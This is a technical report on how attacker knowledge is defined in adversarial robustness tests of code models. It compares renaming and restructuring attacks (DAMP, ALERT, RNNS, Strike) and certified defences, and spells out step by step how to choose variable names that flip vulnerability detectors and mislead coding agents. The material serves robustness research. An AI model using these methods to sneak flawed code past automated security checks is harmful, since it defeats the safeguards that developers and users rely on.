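# Attacker knowledge in adversarial robustness tests of code models

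## Code models, behaviour-preserving edits and attacker access

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and labels, summarises, searches or completes it. Software teams use code models to flag functions that may contain a security flaw, find duplicated code, or finish a half-written function. A code model can change its answer when somebody edits a program without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming a local variable or inserting code that never runs. An adversarial robustness test measures how often an attacker can change the model's answer with such edits. The tester plays the attacker, and the model under attack is called the victim model. Before trying any edits, the tester has to decide what the attacker knows.

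### Why a new name can change the answer

Several attack papers have chosen the same victim, a model that predicts a Java method's name from its body. Alon, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *code2seq*, built it around the abstract syntax tree, a tree whose inner nodes are constructs such as loops and declarations and whose leaves hold names and types. The model samples 200 paths between pairs of leaves, turns each path into a vector, and generates the method's name word by word from those vectors. Variable names come in at the ends of the paths. The model cuts each name into subtokens (ArrayList becomes Array and List), looks up a learned vector for each subtoken and adds the vectors together:

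encode(w) = Σ E_s, summed over the subtokens s of the name w

Here E_s is the vector that the model learned for subtoken s. Renaming a local variable in Java throughout its scope, to a name that nothing else uses, doesn't change what the program computes. But code2seq then receives a different vector for the variable in every path that starts or ends at it, and nothing in the model's design guarantees that its prediction will stay the same.

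Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly (2021), in *STRATA*, print a small example. A method loops over a list of integers, adds each one to a local variable called "total" and returns the result. The model predicts the name "sum", which is right. Rename "total" to "answer" and the prediction becomes "getInt". (The printed snippet mixes list and array syntax and would not compile, but code2seq only needs code that parses.)

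Relying on names is reasonable, since a variable called "total" usually does hold a total. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced names first with bare placeholders and then with names from an unrelated program. Performance generally fell across these changes, and the outputs often drifted toward what the borrowed names suggested. The effect shrank when the surrounding code was enough to work out the answer. The larger models they tested, among them GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are now old, but renaming also misleads newer ones. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested six language models from 2024 and 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and a smaller specialised model on vulnerability detection. Renaming attacks misled all seven, and a model's performance on unedited code showed little correlation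 with its robustness. The attacker's choice of name also matters. In *NameTrap* (2026), a test on six coding agents, deliberately chosen names succeeded 31.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 11.8 per cent for random names and 6.6 per cent for neutral names.

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) present some evidence on the other side in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict what a variable does, such as accumulate a total, from a model's internal activations. After the variables were given neutral names, the probes lost only 0.6 to 1.7 points on a ranking measure where chance scores 50 and perfection 100. However, the model's answers may not reflect everything in its activations, and names chosen by an attacker could have a different effect from neutral ones. Still, names seem to be one signal among several, and an attacker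 has to find names that outweigh the other signals.

### How a test keeps score

Developers fit the model's parameters on a training split, use a validation split to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and keep a test split for the final measurement. *code2vec* (2018), which introduced an earlier model for the same task, shuffled the files of all projects before splitting them, so one project can supply both training and test methods. An attacker who holds the training split of a dataset shuffled this way may well hold code closely related to the programs under test. Alon and colleagues split by project instead. Their smallest dataset, Java-small, has nine projects for training, one for validation and one for testing.

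Attack success rate is the share of correctly handled programs for which the attacker finds an edit that changes the output. It excludes programs that the victim model already gets wrong and, for renaming attacks, programs without a local variable to rename. This can remove a good part of the test split. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), which introduced a renaming attack called ALERT, one victim correctly classified 63.76 per cent of 2,732 test functions as vulnerable or clean, so at most about 1,740 functions can enter the success rate. On clone detection, where the model decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing, the corresponding victim was right 96.97 per cent of the time, so nearly every test example counts.

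Predicted names call for a measure that gives partial credit, and the usual one is the F1 score over subtokens. Precision P is the share of predicted subtokens that occur in the real name, and recall R is the share of the real name's subtokens that occur in the prediction. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*code2vec* gives the example of a method named `countLines`. A prediction of `linesCount` gets a full F1 score of 1 because the measure ignores word order, as *Assessing Project-Level Fine-Tuning of ML4SE Models* (2022) points out. A prediction of `count` has perfect precision but a recall of one half, which gives an F1 of about 0.67. A prediction of `countBlankLines` has perfect recall but a precision of two thirds, which gives an F1 of 0.8. `getInt` and `sum` have no words in common, so predicting one for the other scores 0.

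A lower F1 under attack means a stronger attack, but the two measures cannot be converted into each other. F1 covers every program in the sample, including those the victim got wrong before the edit, and an edit can even raise it by accident. F1 also depends on which programs the tester includes. Springer and colleagues dropped all methods without local variables, which cut their Java test set from about 57,000 methods to about 40,000. Keeping those methods would have raised the F1 under attack, because a renaming attack cannot change them.

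### An attack as four choices

Attacks on code models look very different from one another on the page, but most of them come down to four choices.

- The candidate pool is the set of edits from which the attacker chooses.
- A score says how promising each candidate is.
- Ranking data is the code, with or without labels, that the attacker uses to compute the scores.
- The selection rule takes the attacker from scores to the edits actually tried.

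Let C be the candidate pool, D the ranking data, and s(c, D) the score of a candidate c. Top-k selection tries the k candidates in C with the highest scores. Sampling draws candidates from C at random, either uniformly or with probabilities that depend on their scores.

For each occurrence of a variable, ALERT uses a pre-trained language model to propose 60 replacement names and keeps as its pool the 30 closest to the original in that model's vector space. This top-k step selects names that look natural, before the attack has measured how much damage they do. The attack then masks each variable in turn and records how far the victim model's confidence in the correct label falls. Starting with the variable that caused the largest fall, it tries all the replacements and stops if one of them flips the answer. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowered confidence most and moves on to the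 next variable. If this greedy search fails, a genetic algorithm recombines the best replacements found so far. The ranking uses only the program under attack and its correct label as data, and every score requires a call to the victim.

Changing only some of the four choices can change an attack's success rate considerably. With CodeBERT, a widely used pre-trained code model, as the vulnerability detector, the greedy search alone had a success rate of 49.42 per cent and the full attack 53.62 per cent. A sampling method using the same pool reached 35.66 per cent. The experimenters capped the sampler at 100 iterations, so the selection rule may not fully explain the gap.

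An attacker could instead score each name by how often it appears in the victim's training code. The scores come from a large body of data and require no calls to the victim, and the same ranking works for every program. This attacker relies almost entirely on the ranking data, whereas ALERT needs no dataset beyond the program it is attacking.

The pool may also include invalid edits, since an edit counts only if the program behaves as before. Shen and colleagues rename only identifiers that the snippet itself defines, and leave out cases where a name can affect what the program does at run time. Often the evidence that behaviour is preserved is weaker. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, let a language model rewrite blocks of code, and they state that they do not claim formal equivalence. They ran the edited programs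 to check behaviour on one executable dataset, and relied on static checks, similarity scores and human judgement for the rest.

### What "access" consists of

Each of the four choices needs some knowledge, and papers usually compress that knowledge into one word. White-box access means access to the victim's parameters and gradients. Query access, often called black-box, means the ability to submit code and see the output without the parameters. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, found these words too coarse when they sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. They separated whether the attacker can query the victim at all, how much detail comes back, how closely the attacker's own data matches the victim's training data, and how much of it there is. For code models it helps to go a little finer:

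- Parameters. Whoever holds them can also compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each input vector.
- Outputs. The victim may return a probability for every class, probabilities for only the likeliest few, or a bare label. Probabilities let the attacker see that an edit is helping before the answer flips.
- Training inputs, meaning the code on which the developers trained the victim, all of it or a part.
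- Training labels. In vulnerability detection these are separate judgements about each function. In method-name prediction the label is the method's own name, so an attacker with the complete source code has the labels as well.
- Token counts, or how often each name or subtoken occurs in the training code. An attacker with the training inputs can count for themselves, but somebody could hold the counts and never see the code.
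- Knowledge of the task and the programming language.
- The query budget, which is the number of times the attacker may call the victim.

Possession of validation data needs the same breakdown into inputs and labels.

It is also easy to overlook whether the attacker knows the correct label of the program under attack, which is separate from knowing the training set's labels. Duan and colleagues call their setting black-box and rule out access to parameters, gradients and private training data, but their search takes the correct label from the benchmark and uses the victim model's confidence in that label. They acknowledge this and say they aim to run controlled tests rather than demonstrate an attack on a live service.

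The other is a pre-trained model related to the victim. ALERT builds its pool with the same base model that the developers fine-tuned to make the victim. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) argues that an attack with this much knowledge of the victim's architecture is better described as grey-box, even if its inventors call it something else. The label "white-box" can also mislead. In *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026), the attacker has full white-box access to a surrogate model rather than to the victim. The attacker holds the surrogate and uses it in place of the victim to find edits, but the two models may differ.

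### Two attackers

Suppose a company publishes the parameters of a vulnerability detector for C code but keeps its training data secret. The first attacker, the downloader, runs the model on a home computer. Suppose a second company offers its detector only as an online service, which answers "vulnerable" or "clean" and accepts 100 calls a day. The second attacker, the annotator, once worked for the contractor that labelled that detector's training set and kept a copy of the data.

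| Item | The downloader | The annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | yes | no |
| Outputs | probabilities | label only |
| Training inputs | none | all |
| Training labels | none | all |
| Token counts | none | yes, by counting |
| Task and language | known | known |
| Query budget | no limit | 100 calls a day |

Most papers would call the downloader white-box and the annotator black-box, but the annotator has more in every row about data. If an evaluation reports only "black-box", readers can't tell whether the attacker is the annotator or a stranger with the same 100 calls and no data, and there is no reason to expect both to have the same success rate.

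Even a stricter definition of "white-box" and "black-box" doesn't cover every attacker. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, take white-box access to include the training datasets, which would exclude the downloader. Their query-based attacker has no training data, and their transfer-based attacker, who finds edits on a surrogate and then tries them on the victim, has no permission to query. The annotator has training data and can query, and so fits neither description. Springer and colleagues use "black-box" in a third way, for an attack that uses token counts from the victim's own training data.

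### Same dataset, same domain, other domain

The survey by Yang and colleagues is more helpful on where an attacker's data comes from. It divides transfer attacks by how the surrogate's training data relates to the victim's. In the same-dataset setting, the two are identical. In the same-domain setting, the attacker draws different examples from the same distribution, and in the cross-domain setting, the distributions differ. The annotator could mount a same-dataset attack. A rival who collected C functions from similar projects and labelled them by similar rules would be in the same-domain setting, and someone with only a general model of code would be in the cross-domain setting.

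Suya and colleagues divide the cases differently. Their category of "complete overlap" covers both an attacker who has the victim's training set and one who has fresh samples from the same source. These situations are quite different in a test of code models, since a company can keep its training set private but can hardly stop anyone from collecting similar public code. This report uses the survey's division, which separates the two. That division was made for surrogates, but it also applies to any ranking data, including token counts.

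The division doesn't account for how much data the attacker has. A same-dataset attacker might have sixteen million methods or fifty. Suya and colleagues treat quantity as a separate dimension, but they distinguish only between enough and not enough data to train a useful model. In 2023 they noted that the literature on image attacks lacked studies that vary the amount of data.

Three questions remain open for an attacker who uses data to rank edits. The first is how many examples the attacker needs for a usable ranking. The second is whether those examples must come from the victim's own training or validation data, or whether code from elsewhere would produce much the same ranking. The third is whether, once the edits are scored, the attacker does better by taking the top k or by sampling among them.

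## The case for testing against an attacker who knows the whole model

A tester can avoid these three questions by giving the attacker the victim model's parameters and gradients and, in the strictest version, also its training data and a full description of any defence. If no attacker with that much knowledge can change the model's answers, it doesn't matter how much data a weaker attacker has.

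*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes the general case for this kind of test. It deals mostly with image classifiers and was written when other researchers soon broke most new defences. Its argument starts from Kerckhoffs' principle, an 1883 rule that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A cipher may have a secret key, but its designer should assume that everyone knows the algorithm. Under the paper's guidelines, a defence may keep a secret only if the owner can easily replace it after a leak and attackers can't extract it by querying the system.

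Parameters and training data make poor secrets by this standard, because replacing leaked parameters means training the model again, and replacing leaked training data may be impossible. Often they are already available to outsiders. Java-large, a dataset for method-name prediction, consists of more than 16 million methods from popular GitHub projects. For *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) obtained all three victim models from the people who had trained them.

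Some owners keep their models' parameters private. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) objects that white-box attacks cannot run on closed services such as ChatGPT, which expose no gradients. But an attacker can compute gradients on a surrogate model. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, edits optimised on small open models also misled the closed models Voyage-code-3 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. On one code-search benchmark, the attack lowered mean reciprocal rank, which measures how near the top a search tool places the right result, by as much as 77 points out of 100. In older work, however, Yefet and colleagues found no significant sign that their edits transferred between models, even those trained on the same dataset. Hidden parameters may therefore protect some models, but an owner can't count on it.

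The second argument is that weak attackers make a model look robust. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A tester who tries a million random inputs has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker who searches for the failure may find it quickly.

Different tests can call for different attackers. A developer who wants to stop outsiders from fooling a particular spam filter should run a different evaluation from a developer who wants to know the worst that could happen to a self-driving car. The argument for testing against an attacker who knows the whole model is strongest when somebody claims that a model is robust without specifying the attacker.

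### How a gradient chooses a new name

Following a gradient works well for images because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but a variable name can't change slightly. Yefet and colleagues solved this problem with DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), which can be used for renaming attacks.

1. Write the variable's name as a list v with one entry for every name in the model's vocabulary. The entry for the current name is 1 and all the others are 0. Multiplying v by the model's table of learned vectors gives the same result as looking up the name, but the attacker can now differentiate the calculation.
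2. Keep the parameters θ fixed and differentiate the loss J, the model's measure of error, with respect to v. To cause any wrong answer, move v so that the loss on the correct label y rises: v′ = v + η∇J(θ, c, y). Here c is the program and η the step size. To cause one particular wrong answer, move v so that the loss on that answer falls: v′ = v − η∇J(θ, c, y_bad).
3. The new list is a mixture of names, so take the name with the largest entry. Reject it if another variable already uses it.
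4. Rename the variable everywhere in the program and run the model. Stop if the answer has changed as intended.
5. Otherwise, compute a new gradient at the new name and repeat, up to a set number of steps.

The attacker can also keep several high-scoring names at each step. On code2vec, Yefet and colleagues kept two names and took two steps.

Each entry of the gradient is the dot product of a candidate name's learned vector and the gradient at the variable's current vector, summed over every occurrence of the variable. If the summed gradient is (2, −1), a name with the vector (3, 0) scores 6 and a name with the vector (1, 1) scores 1. One backward pass through the model therefore ranks the whole vocabulary, and the only data the attacker needs for the ranking is the program under attack and its label. However, the vocabulary comes from the training code, so even an attacker who has only downloaded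 the model learns something about that code.

DAMP's results varied a great deal by model and task. The following attack success rates are for renaming a single variable.

| Victim model | Language and task | Any wrong answer | A chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Java, predicting a method's name | 94% | 17% to 89%, depending on the answer |
| GGNN | C#, choosing the variable for a blank | 42% | 31% |
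| GNN-FiLM | C#, choosing the variable for a blank | 16% | 12% |

The two C# models under attack are graph neural networks, which represent a program as a network of linked elements. They choose among at most a handful of variables, while code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names and so has many more possible wrong answers.

Random names changed code2vec's answer 66 per cent of the time with the same number of tries, so using the gradient raised the success rate by 28 points, to 94 per cent. The 89 per cent is the best result among ten target answers, and the average over all ten is about 39 per cent. On that target, a baseline that ranked names only by counts from the training set did slightly better, at 91 per cent. These models are old, so the success rates of attacks on them are little guide to how current models would perform.

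Yefet and colleagues also tested a defence that finds the variable name least like the others and hides it from the model. It cut the success rate of untargeted renaming from 94 to about 26 per cent. But their attacker knew only the model, not the defence, and Carlini and colleagues consider such a test a bare minimum. An attacker who knew about the defence could search for harmful names that also resemble the others, so the true success rate could be far higher than 26 per cent.

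### Several edits in a row

DAMP changes one name. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, defined a stronger attacker, the k-adversary, who applies k behaviour-preserving transformations in sequence. (This k counts edits and has nothing to do with top-k selection.) Let q be a sequence of k transformations together with their details, such as the new name in a renaming, and let Q^k be the set of all such sequences. For a model with parameters w, a program x and its correct label y, the k-adversary looks for the sequence that does the most damage:

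max L(w, q(x), y), over all q in Q^k

L is the loss, and q(x) is the edited program. Robust training then chooses the parameters that keep this worst loss low on average:

min over w of E[ max over q in Q^k of L(w, q(x), y) ]

E is the average over programs and labels. Ordinary training has the same form without the inner maximum.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly at a realistic size. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-hard, which makes a fast exact method very unlikely. They approximate a solution by listing sequences of transformations, leaving a hole wherever a transformation needs a name or a string, and filling the holes with a gradient step much like DAMP's. Their eight transformations give more than 32,000 sequences of length five, so for k = 5 they tested only a random sample. They trained with k = 1, which gives only eight sequences, to limit computation.

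Robust training helped considerably. On Java-small, a model that reads code as a sequence of subtokens had an F1 score of 37.8, which fell to 23.3 under a one-edit attack. After robust training, it scored 40.7 without the attack and 32.0 under it. Robust training also helped against longer sequences of edits. On another Java dataset, five edits lowered the ordinary model's score from 32.3 to 9.8, but the robustly trained model's only from 37.8 to 29.7.

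The same experiments show how a weak attacker can mislead a tester. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues renamed a local variable at random, code2seq lost no F1, but it lost 2.5 points when they used the gradient to choose the name. Inserting print statements lowered F1 by 3.8 points under the random attack and 10.2 under the gradient attack. The researchers also trained some models against random edits and others against gradient-chosen ones. The two groups did about equally well under random attack, and only the gradient attack showed that the models trained against gradient-chosen edits were more robust.

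### Why full access can still miss the worst edit

A model that is robust to an attacker with full knowledge is also robust to attackers who know less, because they choose from the same permitted edits. But a test runs only one particular search, so the damage it finds is a lower bound on the most damage a permitted edit could do.

DAMP estimates the score for a new name from the gradient at the current name. The estimate may be wrong if the two names are far apart in the model's vector space, because the gradient can change between them. Yefet and colleagues say that their search is not guaranteed to succeed. The attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues has a further weakness, since it picks the place to edit at random and uses the gradient only to choose what to put there. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, used gradients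 to choose the place as well and raised the attack success rate by a factor of 1.5. The earlier attacker also had full access to the model, so the improvement came entirely from a better search.

Carlini and colleagues accept that no attack is strongest against every model. They recommend running gradient-free attacks alongside gradient attacks. If the gradient-free attack does better, they take this as strong evidence of gradient masking, where the model's gradients no longer point towards harmful changes. A gradient-free attack has beaten a gradient attack on code models, but long jumps between names could also explain that result.

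Different attacks may also succeed on different programs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends taking the most damaging attack for each input before averaging. If one attack breaks half the programs and a second breaks the other half, each has a success rate of 50 per cent, but together they break every program. If an attacker who holds training data can use a ranking based on it to find edits that the gradient search misses, a white-box test without that ranking will overstate the model's robustness.

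### Guarantees that cover every permitted edit

A proof can cover edits that no search has found. The simplest proof is for a model whose input contains no variable names. Yefet and colleagues built one by replacing every variable name with an "unknown" symbol during both training and testing, so renaming variables cannot change its output. Its F1 score was about 90 on programs that the original model had labelled perfectly.

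Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, try to guarantee robustness to renaming while keeping the identifier names. Their method, ENBECOME, makes 100 copies of a program, picks 90 per cent of the identifiers in each copy at random, and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in them. The model labels every copy, and the method outputs the majority label. They then calculate a certified radius r, the number of identifiers that anyone could rename without changing the majority label.

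The proof assumes that each copy leaves m of the program's h identifiers intact and completely hides the rest. If an attacker renames r identifiers, the chance that a copy still shows at least one of the new names is

β = 1 − C(h − r, m) / C(h, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. All the other copies look exactly as they would have looked without the attack, so the attacker can influence only a share β of the votes. Let p_low and p_high be the lower and upper confidence bounds on the share of copies that get the correct label. The method certifies r renamings if

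p_low − β × p_high > 0.5

Suppose a program has ten identifiers and each copy keeps one of them intact, so β = r/10. If the model labels all 100 copies correctly, p_low is about 0.93. Subtracting β leaves about 0.53 for four renamings, which is enough, but only about 0.43 for five, which is not.

Han and colleagues report an average radius of 1.63 for defect detection, where programs have 6.55 identifiers on average, and 2.39 for clone detection, where they have 8.20. The guarantee for a valid radius r covers every renaming of up to r identifiers, whether the attacker found the new names from gradients, from counts over the victim's training code or by guessing. It therefore needs no assumption about the attacker's data.

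The certificate does need other assumptions. It applies to the majority vote and not to the underlying model, which *Position* (2025) describes as a feature of this whole family of methods for numerical inputs. It holds with a stated statistical confidence, and only for programs that the vote labels correctly, about 62 per cent of them in defect detection. It covers only renaming. The vote also cut the success rate of CODA, an attack that changes program structure, from 44 to 12 per cent in defect detection, but that is a test result without a proof. Carlini and colleagues add that proofs of this kind generally cover only the particular inputs examined.

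The proof also has two gaps. One step multiplies the probability of a correct label by β as though the two events were independent, which they may not be. Subtracting the whole of β instead of β × p_high would fix this but make the radii somewhat smaller. The second gap is more serious. The proof requires the hidden identifiers to be removed completely, but ENBECOME only edits their characters, and a name with one extra letter still shows most of what the attacker wrote. Copies of the original and the attacked program can therefore differ even where the proof treats them as identical. Replacing the chosen identifiers with blank placeholders would close this gap but might change the model's accuracy and the radii. The published radii are not proven for the procedure that Han and colleagues ran.

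## The case for testing against an attacker who can only query

Many code models run on a company's servers, where outsiders can only submit code and receive an answer. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* and *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) both give this as the reason for attacking without using the model's parameters or gradients. On this view, the tester should give the attacker only query access, because a test that grants more may measure a danger that the owner of the service doesn't face.

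The attacker usually has no access to the training data either. Evaluations often include a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do, and the threat models from 2026 differ on training data. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, give their attacker "no prior knowledge of the model's internal architecture or training data". Duan and colleagues rule out only "private training data" and let the attacker use public code. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, grant "query-only access" and exclude parameters, gradients and architecture, but don't mention training data in their threat model.

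Queries also cost money, and thousands of nearly identical programs may look suspicious to the model's owner. Liu and colleagues assume that prices and rate limits rule out millions of calls. The cost is much higher for agents, which take many steps and use tools to complete a task. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could find known vulnerabilities in edited software, with a default limit of $2 or 100 steps per task. Testing one agent on every task in the benchmark with 21 kinds of edit would have cost about $24,000. They used a subset of the tasks, and the experiments still cost about $10,000.

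A test with full access to the model also does not measure defences that belong to the service, such as a cap on calls, a log of odd requests or a policy of returning only labels. An owner who wants to know whether those defences work has to test through the interface.

Attacks that need only a model's outputs are also practical for comparing models, because they can run on very different designs. DAMP, the gradient attack on variable names, treats each name as a single vocabulary entry. CodeBERT splits names into pieces, and *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* concludes that DAMP doesn't apply to CodeBERT.

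### How ALERT spends its queries

ALERT takes its substitute variable names from the victim's base model and keeps the 30 closest to the original. CodeBERT would split a name like `index2dict` into `index`, `2` and `dict`, so ALERT predicts replacements for each piece and joins them into new names. It merges the lists from every place the variable occurs and removes duplicates, keywords and illegal names.

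To decide which variable to rename first, ALERT hides names and measures the fall in the victim's confidence. If M(c)[y] is the confidence in the correct label y for program c, the fall from hiding the name at position i is

IS_i = M(c)[y] − M(c with position i hidden)[y]

A variable's importance is the sum of these falls in confidence over all its occurrences. Suppose the victim is 90 per cent confident in the correct label. One variable occurs three times, and hiding any one occurrence lowers the confidence to 85 per cent. Another occurs once, and hiding it lowers the confidence to 80 per cent. The first variable scores 0.15 and the second 0.10, so ALERT starts with the first.

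The greedy search works through the variables in this order. If the genetic algorithm has to take over, each member of its starting population renames one variable, using the best name the greedy search found for it. The algorithm creates new members by combining parts of two members' lists of renamings or, less often, by changing one renaming at random. It keeps the members that lower the victim's confidence most.

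The calls that measure importance count as queries, and so does every candidate the two searches try. Calls to the pre-trained model that proposes the names don't count, because the attacker runs that model. For a program with five variables and 30 names for each, the greedy search can take 150 calls. The genetic algorithm can then run for 25 rounds with 64 new members per round, for another 1,600 calls. The annotator from the first section, who has 100 calls a day, could spend more than two weeks on one program.

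The annotator would have a second problem, because that service returns only a label. Unless hiding a name flips the label, the annotator sees no change, and so can't rank the variables or tell a promising name from a useless one. ALERT therefore needs an interface that returns more than a label.

ALERT's pool of names doesn't draw on the victim's task data. The names also look natural, which matters if people review the code before a model sees it. Four programmers rated how well the new names fitted on a scale from 1 to 5. ALERT's names averaged close to 4, while names from an older attack, MHM (Metropolis-Hastings Modifier), averaged about 2. MHM draws new names at random and uses the victim's outputs to decide whether to keep each change.

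### How RNNS learns from earlier attempts

ALERT has to query the victim model for every name it tries, so a larger pool of names means more queries. To search a large pool without the extra queries, Zhang and colleagues developed RNNS (Representation Nearest Neighbor Search), which uses the results of earlier attempts to predict which names are worth trying next.

1. Collect all the distinct variable names in a dataset and turn each into a vector with a separate encoder.
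2. Replace each variable in the program with 16 fixed short names in turn and measure how much the victim's probabilities vary. Begin with the variable that produces the most variation.
3. Pick a point in the vector space, called the search seed. At first this is the vector of the original name. Find the 60 names nearest to the seed, leaving out any whose vector is too far from the original's or whose length differs from it by four characters or more.
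4. Try these names on the victim. Stop if one changes the answer. Otherwise, keep the name that lowers confidence in the correct label most.
5. Move the seed a little past that name, in the direction of recent improvements, and return to step 3. Allow at most six rounds for each variable.

Let E(n) be the vector of name n, and let m be a running average of recent moves, which starts at zero. The update in step 5 is

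m ← 0.8m + 0.2[E(current name) − E(previous name)]

seed = E(current name) + m

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions and the original name is at (0, 0). If the best name in the first round is at (1, 0), then m becomes (0.2, 0) and the next seed is (1.2, 0). If the best name in the second round is at (1, 1), then m becomes (0.16, 0.2) and the seed moves to (1.16, 1.2). Finding the names near a seed takes no calls to the victim, but trying them takes up to 360 calls for each variable.

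Zhang and colleagues used RNNS, ALERT and MHM to attack three pre-trained models on six tasks each, for a total of 18 victims. RNNS had the highest success rate on all 18 and needed the fewest calls on eight. On the CodeBERT vulnerability detector, it succeeded 69.18 per cent of the time with an average of 588 calls per program, compared with 52.29 per cent and 1,080 calls for ALERT.

However, the two attacks also get their names from different places. The introduction to RNNS describes its pool as coming from public code, while the method section takes the names from "the current dataset", without specifying a split. Both can be true, because the datasets are public benchmarks, but "the current dataset" most naturally means the dataset for the victim's own task. If that reading is right, RNNS draws on the victim's task data and ALERT does not, so some of RNNS's advantage may come from its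 pool. Zhang and colleagues say that a small or uniform pool can lower the success rate.

### Five attacks compared

*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison of such attacks. It tested five attacks on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, which are small and old by today's standards. The models performed clone detection, vulnerability detection and code summarisation, which means describing code in words. On summarisation, an attack succeeded if the new summary scored zero on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text.

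Each task had 4,000 target programs, so running five attacks on three models and three tasks could give 180,000 attacked programs, with each program counted up to 15 times. More than 150,000 remained after the usual exclusions for attack success rates, and attacking them took over 100 million calls.

| Attack | How it edits the program | Average success rate | Average calls per program |
|---|---|---|---|
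| MHM | Draws random names and keeps some of them | 57.83% | 1,614 |
| WIR-Random | Ranks variables by importance, then tries random names | 38.77% | 213 |
| ACCENT | Tries names with vectors close to the original's | 36.40% | 160 |
| ALERT | Tries names predicted from the surrounding code | 20.32% | 1,946 |
| StyleTransfer | Changes structure, for example by swapping one kind of loop for another | 12.12% | 446 |

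Three of the four renaming attacks, WIR-Random, ACCENT and ALERT, were limited to 30 candidate names for each identifier. The fourth, MHM, had a much looser cap of 30 names in each of 100 rounds. StyleTransfer had no such cap and generated 500 edited versions of each program.

The ranking depends on how much the number of calls matters. MHM comes first if it doesn't matter, but MHM needed more than seven times as many calls as WIR-Random. At 100 calls a day, the annotator would need about 16 days for an average program with MHM and two or three with WIR-Random. For an agent that costs up to $2 a run, ALERT's average of 1,946 calls could come to almost $3,900 for a single program. According to the deployment argument, queries are scarce, but testers often run these attacks on their own copies of the models, where queries are cheap.

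The pool of candidate names also affects how the attacks rank. On clone detection with CodeBERT, *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* reports a success rate of 27.79 per cent for ALERT and 20.05 per cent for MHM. Du and colleagues found 14.48 per cent for ALERT and 47.13 per cent for MHM. MHM was limited to ALERT's natural-looking names in the earlier experiment but could use random names in the later one. ALERT's rate also changed between the two studies, so the pool can't explain the whole difference, but it probably explains much of MHM's improvement. With random names, MHM and WIR-Random produced the code least similar to the original, so a human reviewer might notice their edits even when the attack on the model succeeds.

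### Where the candidate names come from

The main objection to query-only tests as researchers run them is that "black-box" describes the attacker's access to the model but not the data used to build the candidate pool. Du and colleagues, for example, list twelve published attacks and record whether each is white-box or black-box, which tasks it covers and how it edits code, but not what data it needs.

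Strike, an attack by Duan and colleagues, shows how this can happen even with a careful threat model. After changing a program's structure, Strike takes new variable names from other programs. It samples 256 programs from a collection, keeps the 32 least similar to the program under attack, and gathers their identifiers. For each variable, it then tries the 30 identifiers most similar to the original name.

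In the experiments, the collection is the part of each benchmark outside the test split. The victim models were fine-tuned for those same benchmarks, so the attacker takes names from their training or validation code. Duan and colleagues consider this consistent with their threat model because the data is public and Strike uses it only for names. But if a company trained its detector on secret code, an outsider couldn't build the collection this way.

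CODA and GraphCodeAttack are similar cases to Strike. CODA, the structural attack from the previous section, needs programs with the opposite label to the one under attack. GraphCodeAttack, another attack without access to parameters, uses training inputs. Even ALERT is not always separate from task data. Du and colleagues used the Java part of CodeSearchNet, a public collection of code, for their summarisation task. On that task, ALERT's names came from CodeBERT, which had already been trained on CodeSearchNet.

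Defenders of query-only tests can reply that public code would supply the same candidates. The vulnerability dataset used for ALERT and RNNS comes from two open-source projects, FFmpeg and QEMU, so anyone could collect the names without seeing the dataset. Strike ignores labels and name counts and looks for programs unlike the one under attack, so those programs probably don't have to come from the victim's training set. ALERT also shows that an attack can work without a pool of task data, although it did worse than attacks using random names in the 2023 comparison.

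This reply is plausible for Strike, but testing it requires running the same attack with names from unrelated projects. Zhang and colleagues came close to this experiment when they removed RNNS's limits on similarity and length, which raised the success rate from 73.39 to 91.74 per cent against a CodeBERT model that identifies a program's author. This shows that a wider choice of names helps, but the names still came from the same pool. If names from elsewhere work equally well, testers can use them without weakening the attack, and their attacker would then match the threat model.

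The reply is also weaker for attacks that use data to score the candidates, because a name's frequency in public code could differ from its frequency in the victim's training set.

### Query-only tests of large language models

In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the agent searching for vulnerabilities is the intruder and the edits are meant to protect the software, which reverses the usual roles. The agent is still the model under test and has to cope with edits that preserve behaviour. The researchers extracted common kinds of edit, such as moving repeated statements into a helper function, from 2,047 public code changes. A language model then applied these edits without knowing where the vulnerability was. The researchers rebuilt each program, ran its tests and confirmed that a known input still triggered the vulnerability.

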